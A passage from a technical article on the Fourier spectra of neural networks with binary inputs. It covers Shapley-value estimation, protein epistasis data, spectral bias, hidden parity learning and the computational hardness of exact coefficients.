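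These speed-ups exclude the initial sparse approximation, which typically takes the longest, so they matter mainly when explaining many outputs of the same model. FastShap also needs initial training, which took between 22 and 46 minutes for four background sets on Entacmaea and between six and a half and ten hours on the graphics-processor data. It must be retrained whenever the background set changes, whereas FourierShap can reuse its spectrum.

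The paper measures accuracy against KernelShap values computed with enough samples to converge. For Entacmaea, the exact sum over all groups is feasible, and both methods matched it on the ten inputs checked. In a separate test on random forests, the researchers kept the coefficients that held at least 99.95% of the energy. The resulting Shapley values had an R² of at least 0.99 against those from TreeSHAP, an exact method for trees.

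Going from coefficients to Shapley values loses information. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) leaves parities of even degree out of its estimate, because they contribute nothing when v is a function of which inputs are present. In the terms used above, x\* has every input present and z has none, so m is the degree of S, and an even m gives zero. A network that computes x₁x₂ therefore has Shapley values of 0 for both inputs, although flipping either one always changes the output. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell this network from a constant one, but could see the interaction in its spectrum.

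### A measured protein landscape

The best-known example of a sparse spectrum in this literature comes from laboratory measurements. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, studied a red and a blue variant of the Entacmaea protein that differ by 13 mutations. They made all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations of these mutations and measured the brightness of each by sorting and sequencing bacteria that carried them.

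The effect of a mutation often depended on which others were present, which biologists call epistasis. In one variant, a mutation at site 197 lowered the brightness from 0.85 to 0.28. When site 143 was also mutated, the same change raised the brightness by 0.49. Poelwijk and colleagues averaged such effects over all backgrounds, which gives the parity coefficients up to sign and a factor of 2^|S|. They found 260 statistically significant coefficients, at degrees up to seven.

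| Coefficients kept | Share of all 8,192 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 48 largest contributions | 0.6% | 0.94 |
| 81 largest contributions | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| all 260 significant ones | 3.2% | 0.98 |
| all of degree two or less (92) | 1.1% | 0.87 |

Comparing the second and last rows shows that the spectrum is sparse but not low-degree. Fitting only single and pairwise effects would take more coefficients and give a worse fit. Irrelevant sites don't fully explain the sparsity, since 11 of the 13 sites appear in at least one significant term.

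The result depended strongly on the basis. When the researchers measured effects relative to the blue variant alone (the AND basis), only 31 terms were significant, and a fit using only these had an R² of −0.04. A reasonable fit required all terms up to degree eleven. Noise may explain some of this, because each parity coefficient averages over all 8,192 measurements, while a low-degree effect relative to one variant uses only a few.

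These results are about the protein, not a neural network. A network that fits all 8,192 measurements closely must have nearly the same spectrum, by Parseval's identity. But a network trained on only a few hundred variants could predict quite different values for the rest, and its spectrum could be much less sparse than the protein's. Researchers have used the dataset to test training methods that push a network towards sparsity, as in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*.

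### Sparsity depends on the output scale

Before computing the coefficients, Poelwijk and colleagues transformed their measurements to reduce distortions that affected all variants alike, such as those from the sorting process. They report that their main conclusions do not depend on this step. But in general, changing the output scale can make a sparse spectrum dense.

Take a sum of single-input effects, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, with no a_i equal to zero. It has n coefficients and no interactions. Its exponential is a product with one factor for each input. Since x_i is either +1 or −1, each factor is

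exp(a_i x_i) = cosh a_i + x_i sinh a_i.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the coefficient of exp(f) at S:

(product of sinh a_i over i in S) · (product of cosh a_i over i not in S).

None of these factors is zero, so all 2^n coefficients are non-zero. The two functions still rank the inputs in the same order, and anyone who knows one can calculate the other.

Whether the spectrum is still sparse in the looser sense depends on the size of the effects. The share of the energy at S is a product too, with a factor p_i for each input in S and 1 − p_i for each input outside it, where

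p_i = sinh² a_i / (cosh² a_i + sinh² a_i).

When the effects are small, p_i is about a_i² and nearly all the energy is at low degree. As the effects grow, p_i approaches 1/2 and the energy approaches an even spread over all frequencies. For example, with ten inputs of equal effect, the single-input coefficients account for 96% of the variance if a = 0.1, 36% if a = 0.5 and 6% if a = 1. Changing an input from −1 to +1 multiplies the output by 1.2 when a = 0.1 and by 7.4 when a = 1.

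Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, study this problem for proteins. They assume that the measured values come from passing a sparse hidden function through an increasing curve. In a simulation with eight binary sites, they drew a random function f with interactions of at most two sites and transformed it to exp(10f), which had a dense spectrum. They then trained a small network on the transformed values with the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the order of the two values in each pair of sequences, not the size of the difference. The network recovered f almost perfectly, up to a shift and a rescaling, and the network's spectrum was again sparse.

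Brookes and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since many other functions would rank the sequences equally well. The test was also easy, with noiseless values for every sequence. They chose the exponential because it exaggerates the effect, whereas the curves in real data tend to be S-shaped. But they report better predictions than with the usual squared error on nearly all tasks in FLIP, a protein data benchmark, so ignoring the scale seems to help in practice too.

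The same thing can happen with a classifier, because its probability is an S-shaped function of its logit. A network whose logit is a plain sum can appear to have many interactions when the probability is expanded, so a claim that a network has a sparse spectrum should always state the output scale. It also seems sensible to try the logit, or the logarithm of a positive output, before concluding that a network is complicated. The error then applies to the new scale. An error of 0.1 in a logarithm is about 10% of the output, which may be too much where the output is large.

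### The problem of long lists

Even a sparse spectrum can be too long to read. Mixon and Peterson (2015), in *Learning Boolean functions with concentrated spectra*, trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They reduced each image to 25 black or white pixels and took the sign of a weighted sum of 150 parities, each of at most three pixels. The classifier got 28 of 3,800 test images wrong (0.74%). The formula is explicit, but it is hard to imagine anyone learning how a zero differs from a one by reading 150 products of pixels. The 81 coefficients of the Entacmaea protein aren't much easier to read, and a larger network could easily need thousands.

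I think this objection is right about reading a list from top to bottom, but there are other ways to use one.

We can search a sparse spectrum. To find out whether two inputs interact, we look for terms that contain both. If there are none, any interactions we missed between them have a total energy no larger than that of the discarded terms.

One can also sum the squared coefficients of all terms in the spectrum that contain an input to get that input's influence, and the formulas for Shapley values reduce thousands of terms to one score per input. Simple counts can be informative too. In the Entacmaea data, sites 143 and 158 each appear in about half of the significant terms, while sites 206 and 231 appear in none.

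Finally, anyone with query access to the network can check a sparse spectrum without trusting whoever produced it. They can draw new random inputs, compare the network's outputs with the sum of the listed terms, and measure the error. A verbal explanation, such as "the classifier looks for a hole in the middle of the digit", is far easier to understand, but it does not predict the output precisely enough for the same test. A researcher could use both by treating the verbal explanation as a guess and searching the list for the terms it implies.

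## Which coefficients do networks learn, and in what order?

If the training set covers only part of the cube, many functions fit it equally well, and the details of training determine which one the network computes. Fully connected networks usually learn coefficients of low degree first. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses "spectral bias" for a similar tendency on continuous inputs, where networks fit slow oscillations before fast ones.

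### Parities and very wide networks

Yang and Salman (2019) proved the main theorem for the cube in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. With random initial weights, the outputs f(x) of such a network at the 2^n corners x are jointly Gaussian with mean 0. The kernel K(x, y) is the average of f(x)f(y) over the random weights. All corners of the cube have the same length, so K(x, y) depends only on the number of positions where x and y agree, and it has the form Φ((x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n) for some function Φ of one variable.

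The kernel K turns any function g into a new function whose value at x is the average of K(x, y)g(y) over all y. According to the theorem, applying this operation to a parity only multiplies the parity by a constant, so the parities are eigenfunctions of the kernel and the constants are their eigenvalues.

To prove this, write y_i = x_i z_i. As y runs over the cube, so does z. Since x_i² = 1, the sum of the x_i y_i equals the sum of the z_i, and χ_S(y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(z). The average of K(x, y)χ_S(y) is therefore χ_S(x) times

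μ_k = average over z of Φ((z₁ + … + zₙ)/n) χ_S(z), where k = |S|.

All inputs play the same role in Φ, so the eigenvalue depends on the degree of S but not on which inputs S contains.

Yang and Salman also showed that the eigenvalues never increase with degree, provided that one looks at even and odd degrees separately:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Gorji and colleagues point out that this result gives no rate. It even allows all the eigenvalues to be equal. Another theorem in the paper shows that, at a fixed degree k, μ_k falls roughly like n^−k as the number of inputs n grows.

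### Before and during training

At initialisation, each degree-k coefficient of the network is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance μ_k. The expected energy at degree k is this variance times the number of frequencies of degree k, so it can be large even when μ_k is small. For example, if n = 10 and μ₅ is a hundredth of μ₁, degree five still has about a quarter as much expected energy as degree one, because it has 252 frequencies and degree one has only ten.

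The activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, affects how simple a random network is. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks with seven inputs and reduced their outputs to +1 or −1. With ReLU activations, which replace negative values by 0, more than 10% of the networks computed the same function. This happened because the kernel places more than 80% of the expected energy at degree zero, so a typical network is almost constant. With an S-shaped activation (erf) and large weights, no two networks computed the same function. In a 32-layer version, all odd-degree eigenvalues were equal and the even ones were zero, so a random network was not biased toward low odd degrees over high ones.

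When all layers train, a second kernel called the neural tangent kernel describes the changes, and the same theorems hold for it. If the network trains on the whole cube with squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in f̂(S) by

1 − 2αμ_k,

where α is the learning rate. Training can diverge if α exceeds 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At half this limit, a coefficient with the largest eigenvalue is correct after one step. If the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, it takes about 460 steps to remove 99% of the error, and if it is 10,000 times smaller, it takes about 46,000. Low degrees come first whenever their eigenvalues are larger.

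Yang and Salman checked these ideas on trained networks with 128 binary inputs and targets of a single degree. Networks tended to do better on a target of degree k if their kernel had a larger share of its expected energy at that degree, but the relationship was loose. The best number of layers increased with the degree of the target, and adding more layers made the results worse.

The kernel treats all frequencies of the same degree alike, so it gives no extra weight to the few that a sparse target contains. This matters a great deal when the training set is small.

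### An experiment with ten inputs

Gorji and colleagues computed the complete, exact spectrum of their small ten-input network after every epoch, or pass through the training set. Their target functions had five non-zero coefficients, one at each degree from 1 to 5, at randomly chosen frequencies. All five coefficients were 1/32, so each term accounts for a fifth of the variance. The training set contained 200 of the 1,024 input strings. They averaged the results over 125 runs, using five targets, five training sets per target and five random seeds per training set.

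The network learned the low-degree terms of the target first and never learned the high-degree terms. Its energy at high degrees stayed close to zero compared with its energy at low degrees. At degrees two and three, the error in the coefficients first fell and then rose again while the energy kept growing, because the network was also learning low-degree coefficients at frequencies that the target does not contain. If Gorji and colleagues had looked only at the five target frequencies, they would have missed these errors and might have concluded that the network had learned a simplified version of the target.

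A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A least-squares fit of the 176 parities of degree three or less to 200 unrelated values typically reproduces about 176/200 = 88% of their variance. The degree-five term is orthogonal to all these parities over the whole cube, but on 200 random strings its values look almost unrelated to them. A network can therefore learn false low-degree coefficients that remove most of the training error caused by the missing term.

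With larger training sets of up to 400 strings, the network put more energy at high degrees but still didn't learn them properly. The same network learned all five terms when Gorji and colleagues penalised the size of its coefficients during training, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

### Low degree is not the same as sparse

*Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) describes networks as biased towards "dense and low-frequency" spectra. The ten-input experiment fits this description well. The target was sparse but had terms up to degree five, while the network's spectrum was lower in degree and less sparse. Gorji and colleagues contrast decision trees, whose spectra are exactly sparse, with networks, whose spectra seem to be dense at low degrees.

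Gorji and colleagues tested whether high-degree terms matter in real data, since a preference for low degrees would still be useful if they did not. For both the Entacmaea protein and the graphics-processor program, they fitted random forests of 100 trees each, which predicted new data almost perfectly and whose exact spectra are easy to compute. They then deleted coefficients either from the highest degree down or from the smallest coefficient up. For the same number of remaining terms, keeping the largest coefficients gave better predictions than keeping those of lowest degree.

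The full set of laboratory measurements for Entacmaea had already shown that, among the protein's 100 largest coefficients, degrees three and four each have energy comparable to that of degree one. A network that learns only low degrees would therefore miss important coefficients.

### The cost of finding a hidden parity

The hardest target for a network that learns low degrees first is one with no low-degree terms. In the hidden parity problem, the target is χ_S for an unknown set S of k inputs, and the network has to find S from random examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is difficult because a guess that contains all but one of the right inputs has zero correlation with the target, the same as a completely wrong guess. The correlation therefore doesn't show how close a wrong guess is.

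The examples contain enough information to identify S. With n = 30 inputs and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets, but the number of examples needed to find the right one grows only like k log n. If the data have no errors, Gaussian elimination finds S quickly. Gradient descent is much slower because it uses the examples only through averages.

When a network is trained on the parity χ_S with squared error, the part of each parameter's gradient that depends on the target is minus the average of χ_S(x) times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. This average is the derivative's coefficient at S. If the derivative is never larger than 1 in size, its squared coefficients sum to at most 1 by Parseval's identity, so at most 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size. Until the network receives a signal, the path of its weights doesn't depend on S. A network with r parameters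 that trains for T steps can therefore receive a signal above τ for at most about rT/τ² different sets S. If there are more sets than that, noise of size τ can completely hide the signal for at least one of them.

Researchers call this type of result a statistical-query lower bound, after a model in which the learner may ask only for noisy averages. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, add the probability δ of success over the random initial weights. Write C(n, k) for the number of sets of size k. If

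rT / (τ²δ) ≤ C(n, k) / 2,

then for some parity of k inputs, training learns nothing about the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The precision τ stands for the amount of data, since an average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m. For fixed k, C(n, k) grows like n^k, so parameters, steps, examples and luck together have to make up a factor of order n^k.

In an extreme case, with n = 100 and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 inputs. For a network with a million parameters, a million steps and τ = 0.01, the chance of success on the hardest parity is then at most about 1 in 27,000. For small problems, the bound rules nothing out. Ten inputs give only 252 sets of five, so the bound cannot explain why the network of Gorji and colleagues missed the degree-five term.

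*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) trained a network with one wide hidden layer to compute the parity of a random subset S of its inputs. Each input belonged to S with probability 1/2, so S typically contained about half of them. The network learned these parities when there were few inputs, but at around 30 inputs it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

The bound depends on the noise as well as on the size of S. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples, can learn parities from a specially designed initialisation, but gradient descent with a small amount of added noise cannot do so in a number of steps polynomial in n. The counting argument also doesn't apply to the parity of all n inputs, because there is only one such parity.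 *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that the initial weights are crucial for learning this parity. It proves that a network can learn the full parity, but that, under some conditions, a network doesn't learn if its first gradient is too close to the gradient for random labels.

### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks can solve small hidden parity problems. They tested 15 configurations, from single neurons to hidden layers of 1,000 units, with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. Each training step used fresh random strings. In every setting, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 20% of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

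In most configurations, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. In a million runs of one setup, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed almost at once, as a random search for S sometimes would. This suggests that training was not a random search, even though the sudden rise looks like one eventually finding S.

Their explanation is that the gradient already contains information about S at the start. A single ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1 illustrates this when the loss is minus the product of its output and the target. The gradient for weight i is then minus the average of χ_S(x)x_i h(x), where h(x) is 1 if the inputs sum to at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The product χ_S(x)x_i is a parity of k − 1 inputs if i is in S, because the factor x_i cancels, and a parity of k + 1 inputs otherwise. Each component of the gradient is therefore minus a coefficient of h,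 at a lower degree for relevant inputs than for irrelevant ones.

For odd n, h is (1 + majority)/2. Suppose n = 5 and S = {1,2}, so the target is x₁x₂. Majority of five bits has coefficients 3/8 at degree one and −1/8 at degree three, and these are halved in h. The first gradient step therefore raises weights 1 and 2 by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16 of it. This single step distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others, even though neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the target on its own and one ReLU neuron can't compute the target.

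Barak and colleagues use the term "Fourier gap" for the difference in size between the coefficients at degrees k − 1 and k + 1 around S. For majority, this gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. They used the gap to prove that a two-layer network can learn a hidden parity, but the proof requires special initial weights and batches of about n^k examples. In the experiments, batches of a single example were often enough. Extending the proof would require lower bounds on the coefficients of functions other than majority, and these bounds are hard to obtain.

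### Progress during the plateau

A simpler network, which Barak and colleagues call a disjoint-PolyNet, shows how training can make steady progress without a visible change in accuracy. The network divides the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one member of S, and outputs the product of k weighted sums, one for each block. Its coefficient at S is the product of the weights on the k members of S.

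If all weights start at 1 and the loss is the same as for the single neuron, the relevant weights share a value w. In the limit of very small steps and unlimited data, w grows at the rate w^(k−1), and the irrelevant weights stay at 1. For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time t in suitable units. The table gives the values for three blocks of ten inputs.

| Time t | Weight w | Coefficient at S | Share of the energy | Accuracy |
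|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 64 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 77% | 100% |

Halfway to t = 1, the coefficient has grown eightfold, but the accuracy has barely moved because the other 999 terms still hold 97% of the energy. The contrast is sharper with larger blocks. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time. Anyone measuring the coefficient at S could predict the sudden rise in accuracy, but in a real problem they would first have to know which S to measure.

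### Staircases

A high-degree term is much easier to learn if the target also contains terms that lead up to it. An example is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose a neuron's weights all start at 0 and the loss is again minus the product of its output and the target. The change in weight i is then proportional to the average of f(x)x_i s(x), where s(x) is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current weighted sum. At first, s is the same for all x, so the average is a multiple of f̂({i}), and only weight 1 moves. After that, s has the form a + bx₁, so the average for weight 2 contains b · f̂({1,2}), and weight 2 starts to move as well. Once s depends on both inputs, it generally has an x₁x₂ term, so the average for weight 3 contains a multiple of f̂({1,2,3}), and weight 3 starts to move too. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, none of the weights would move from 0. Learning would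 have to start from random weights instead and rely on the small coefficients they give s.

In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues study functions whose high-degree coefficients can all be reached from lower-degree ones along such chains. They prove that a certain class of networks can learn these staircase functions in polynomial time when trained one layer at a time. In their experiments, more standard networks also learned them with ordinary SGD. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) presents a related condition as necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn sparse functions with SGD.

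A staircase can add several new inputs in one step, as in x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, where the second term adds three. Edelman and colleagues cite later evidence that the size of the largest step determines how long a network needs to learn a sparse function. By this measure, a degree-ten term at the end of a chain that adds one input at a time can be easier to learn than an isolated degree-three term, so degree alone is a poor guide to the order in which networks learn coefficients.

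### Data and width

With a fixed training set, a network can also memorise the examples without finding the parity. Barak and colleagues saw networks reach zero training error first and learn the parity only much later, a delay known as grokking. This happened even with far fewer than n^k examples, in runs that used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Edelman and colleagues studied how much width, the number of neurons in the hidden layer, can make up for a lack of data. They gave each neuron only s non-zero initial weights. A neuron whose non-zero weights fall on relevant inputs needs fewer examples to find the rest of S, and a wider layer is more likely to contain such a neuron. For s < k, their theorem requires a width of order (n/k)^s and a sample of order (n/k)^(k−s−1). Each additional non-zero weight therefore multiplies the required width by n/k and divides the required sample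 by the same factor. They found the same kind of trade-off in experiments with two-layer networks, where they ran each combination of width and sample size 50 times.

This is compatible with Barak and colleagues' finding that, beyond a certain width, adding neurons no longer shortens training. Their networks received fresh examples at every step, so data were never scarce, and extra width can reduce the number of examples needed even if it doesn't reduce the number of training steps.

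Width doesn't help in this way if the network stays in the kernel regime, where its weights hardly move from their initial values. Edelman and colleagues note that the number of training examples must then grow like n^k, however wide the network is.

### Easier inputs and product networks

Hidden parities are hard to learn partly because the inputs are uniformly random. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) uses a different input distribution, under which each relevant input correlates with the target. At the first step, the weights on those inputs then receive a large gradient and the other weights a very small one, so a network can find S quickly.

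*Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* (Larue, Dufrène and colleagues, ICML 2026) changes both the inputs and the network. Each of the N input bits equals 1 with probability at most 1/N. At exactly 1/N, about 37% of the strings contain a single 1. Such a string shows whether that bit belongs to S, because changing one bit of the all-zero string changes the parity only if the bit is in S. The network's neurons multiply their inputs instead of adding them, which suits a parity. With both changes, gradient descent found parities among up to 100,000 inputs, and the paper gives conditions under which it provably converges.

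This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes uniform inputs. It requires someone to choose the training strings and to know in advance that the target is a parity. It is impressive for problems where both are possible, such as learning error-correcting codes, but we can infer little from it about which coefficients a standard network learns from ordinary data.

### Why degree five can go missing

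The success of Barak and colleagues and the failure in the ten-input experiment of Gorji and colleagues are easier to reconcile side by side.

| | Gorji and colleagues | Barak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | sum of five parities, of degrees 1 to 5 | one parity of degree 2, 3 or 4 |
| Number of inputs | 10 | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Training data | 200 fixed strings (100 to 400 in variants) | fresh strings at every step |
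| Result reported | average over 125 runs | whether at least 20% of runs succeed at the best learning rate |

The most important difference is probably the data. For n = 10, about 7,700 random draws are enough to cover all 1,024 strings, or eight steps with batches of 1,024. A network that receives fresh strings therefore soon trains on the entire cube, where false coefficients always increase the error. For n = 30, the cube has about a billion strings, so the networks have to generalise, but they still receive new examples throughout training.

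Kernel theory gives a rough idea of what a network can learn from 200 fixed strings. In the kernel regime, training can change the network's function only within a space of at most 200 dimensions, one for each string. This space contains a share of each parity's energy, and the shares sum to at most 200 over all 1,024 parities. If the space almost completely contains the 176 parities of degree three or less, about 24 remains for the other 848, an average of about 3% of each one's energy. With 400 strings, the space can contain most of the 386 parities up to degree four but hardly any of degree five. The network of Gorji and colleagues was not infinitely wide, so this is only an estimate, but it fits what they saw.

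The intermediate terms gave little help because Gorji and colleagues chose their frequencies at random. The degree-five frequency contains all four inputs of the degree-four frequency in only 2.4% of cases, so the targets were rarely complete staircases. A network might have learned the degree-five term from the same 200 strings if it had been wider with sparse initial weights, or if it had been trained for much longer with weight decay.

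The two studies also use different standards. Barak and colleagues count a configuration as a success even when 80% of its runs fail, while the same runs would give a low average coefficient in the plots of Gorji and colleagues. The main tests of Barak and colleagues also stop at degree four.

### Transformers and sensitivity

Researchers often describe this bias in transformers in terms of sensitivity, the average number of inputs that change the output when flipped alone. For outputs of ±1, sensitivity is the sum of all the influences, which equals the sum of |S| f̂(S)² over all S. Low sensitivity means that most of the energy is at low degrees. Majority of three bits has a sensitivity of 1.5, and a parity of k inputs has a sensitivity of k. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 as evidence that many kinds of networks prefer low-degree solutions on binary inputs, but in their own theorems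 they assume this preference and derive its consequences. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) links a preference for simple functions to transformers' failure to learn from noisy features. Transformers can still learn some sensitive functions. The small transformers of Barak and colleagues learned parities of up to four inputs, although they needed batches of at least 16 examples. These results don't establish that transformers have sparse spectra, since low degree doesn't guarantee sparsity.

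## Why is the exact spectrum out of reach for large inputs?

Gorji and colleagues could follow every coefficient of their ten-input network through training because its Boolean cube has only 1,024 corners. Each additional input doubles that number. The table assumes that a computer runs the network a million times a second and stores each output in four bytes.

| Inputs n | Network runs (2^n) | Time | Storage |
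|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond | 4 kB |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 4 MB |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 4 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 4 TB |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 4,500 TB |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years | – |

A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more inputs in the same time.

The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform adds little to these times. For n = 30, it needs about 32 billion additions, which take about half a minute at a billion per second. Multiplying by the full Hadamard matrix, as Gorji and colleagues do for their small network, becomes impractical at much smaller n, because the matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries for n = 20.

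A training method that penalises the exact spectrum has to run the network on every string in the cube at every step. For 10,000 steps, this takes about three hours with 20 inputs and four months with 30, not counting the time to compute gradients. More scalable methods run the network on far fewer strings per step.

### A formula inside a network

If we can only query the function and know nothing else about it, computing even one coefficient exactly requires all 2^n outputs. Each output contributes to every coefficient with weight 2^−n or −2^−n, so a single missing output leaves every coefficient uncertain.

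A network's weights determine all 2^n outputs, and therefore all the coefficients. However, a fast method for calculating the coefficients directly from the weights of any network is very unlikely to exist, because a small network can encode a hard logical problem.

Take three bits with values 0 and 1 and the formula

(b₁ OR b₂) AND (b₂ OR b₃) AND (NOT b₁ OR NOT b₃).

Each bracket is called a clause, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. To turn it into a ReLU network, we first give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The neuron starts from 1 and subtracts the value of each term in the clause, where NOT b has the value 1 − b:

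u₁ = ReLU(1 − b₁ − b₂)

u₂ = ReLU(1 − b₂ − b₃)

u₃ = ReLU(1 − (1 − b₁) − (1 − b₃)) = ReLU(b₁ + b₃ − 1).

If both terms of a clause are false, nothing is subtracted and the neuron outputs 1. If at least one is true, the sum is 0 or negative and the ReLU outputs 0. A second layer then checks that no clause is false:

f = ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃).

For inputs of ±1, we substitute b_i = (1 − x_i)/2, which changes only the weights and biases. For example, the first neuron becomes ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2).

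| b₁ b₂ b₃ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight strings make the formula true, so the average output, f̂(∅), is 3/8. The same construction turns any formula with m clauses into a network with m + 1 neurons. Multiplying f̂(∅) by 2^n gives the number of strings that satisfy the formula, so computing this one coefficient exactly is at least as hard as counting those strings.

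Counting the strings that satisfy a Boolean formula is #P-hard, so a fast method would also solve every other problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. *On the representation of Boolean and real functions as Hamiltonians* (Hadfield, 2018), which translates functions of bits into operators for quantum computers, concludes that computing f̂(∅) is also #P-hard. Even deciding whether f̂(∅) is zero is hard, because it is zero exactly when no string satisfies the formula. A fast way to decide this would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) uses a similar encoding to show that counting the inputs on which a ReLU network violates a given safety property is #P-complete.

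Coefficients at nonempty sets can also be hard to compute. If we add a new bit b₀ and a clause that contains only b₀, the output becomes f · (1 − x₀)/2, and its coefficient at {0} is −f̂(∅)/2. The total energy is hard to compute too. Since f only takes the values 0 and 1, f² equals f, so by Parseval's identity the total energy is f̂(∅).

### How much the weights can help

A stronger assumption gives a more precise bound on the running time. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that as clauses get longer, no method can decide whether a formula is satisfiable much faster than trying all 2^n strings. If this is true, computing f̂(∅) exactly takes close to 2^n steps for some networks, even with access to all the weights.

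Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, show that the hypothesis also limits approximation. If it holds, no algorithm given the complete network and a time budget N can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about 1/√N, relative to the network's root-mean-square output. Averaging the outputs on random inputs achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

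The theorem covers averages over all real inputs between 0 and 1, and its encoding uses three hidden layers to handle the values in between. But the encoding also gives the formula's truth value when every input is 0 or 1, so the argument should also apply to the Boolean cube.

These results are for the worst case, where a network encodes an arbitrary formula. Networks trained on real data could be easier. Feischl and colleagues leave open whether a useful class of networks allows faster methods, but they show that requiring sparse connections, bounded outputs and weights from a small fixed set is not enough.

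### Estimating one coefficient

An approximate value of a single coefficient is cheap. If the output always lies between −1 and 1, so does f(x)χ_S(x), and its average over the cube is f̂(S). We can therefore draw m random strings, run the network on each, and average the products. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this estimate is off by ε or more:

probability of error ≥ ε is at most 2 · exp(−mε²/2).

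Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε².

For an error below 0.05 with 99% confidence, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so m = 800 · ln 200, or about 4,240 runs. A computer doing a million runs a second needs about four milliseconds. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a network with 20,000 inputs needs the same number of runs as one with 20. *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals* (2013) gives the same dependence on ε and δ for functions with outputs between 0 and 1.

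More precision requires many more runs, since dividing ε by ten multiplies m by 100. An error below 0.001 takes about 10.6 million runs, which still finish in only eleven seconds. But an error of 2^−n would require more runs than there are corners.

Estimation can be easy even when exact computation is hard. If exactly one string satisfies a formula on 50 bits, f̂(∅) is about 10^−15. An estimate of 0 is off by only that amount, but anyone who treated it as exact would wrongly conclude that the formula has no solution.

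### Which coefficient to estimate?

To estimate a coefficient this way, we have to specify its frequency first. With 100 inputs, there are 79,375,496 frequencies of degree five or less. We can reuse the same random strings for all of them, but we need more strings to be confident that none of the estimates is badly wrong. For M frequencies, replacing δ with δ/M is enough, which gives m = 800 · ln(200M). The table shows m for 100 inputs and the time needed to compute and add up the products at a billion per second.

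| Frequencies considered | Number M | Network runs m | Time for the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| one named in advance | 1 | 4,240 | 4 microseconds |
| all of degree 5 or less | 79 million | 18,800 | 25 minutes |
| all of degree 10 or less | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 28,700 | 18 years |
| all | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 59,700 | 2 × 10¹⁸ years |

About 60,000 network runs are enough to estimate all 2^100 coefficients to within 0.05. The runs take less than a tenth of a second, but averaging over them for every coefficient would take far too long. Data are not the bottleneck for sparse Boolean functions either. In *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions*, Haviv and Regev (2015) prove that on the order of n · k log k random samples are enough to determine exactly a Boolean function with at most k non-zero coefficients.

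The usual way to shorten the search is to set a maximum degree. *On Learning Thresholds of Parities and Unions of Rectangles* describes estimating all low-degree terms when they hold much of a function's energy. Mixon and Peterson similarly chose the 150 parities in their digit classifier from the 2,626 of degree three or less, based on how closely they matched the labels. Raising the maximum degree made their program much slower and did not improve the classifier.

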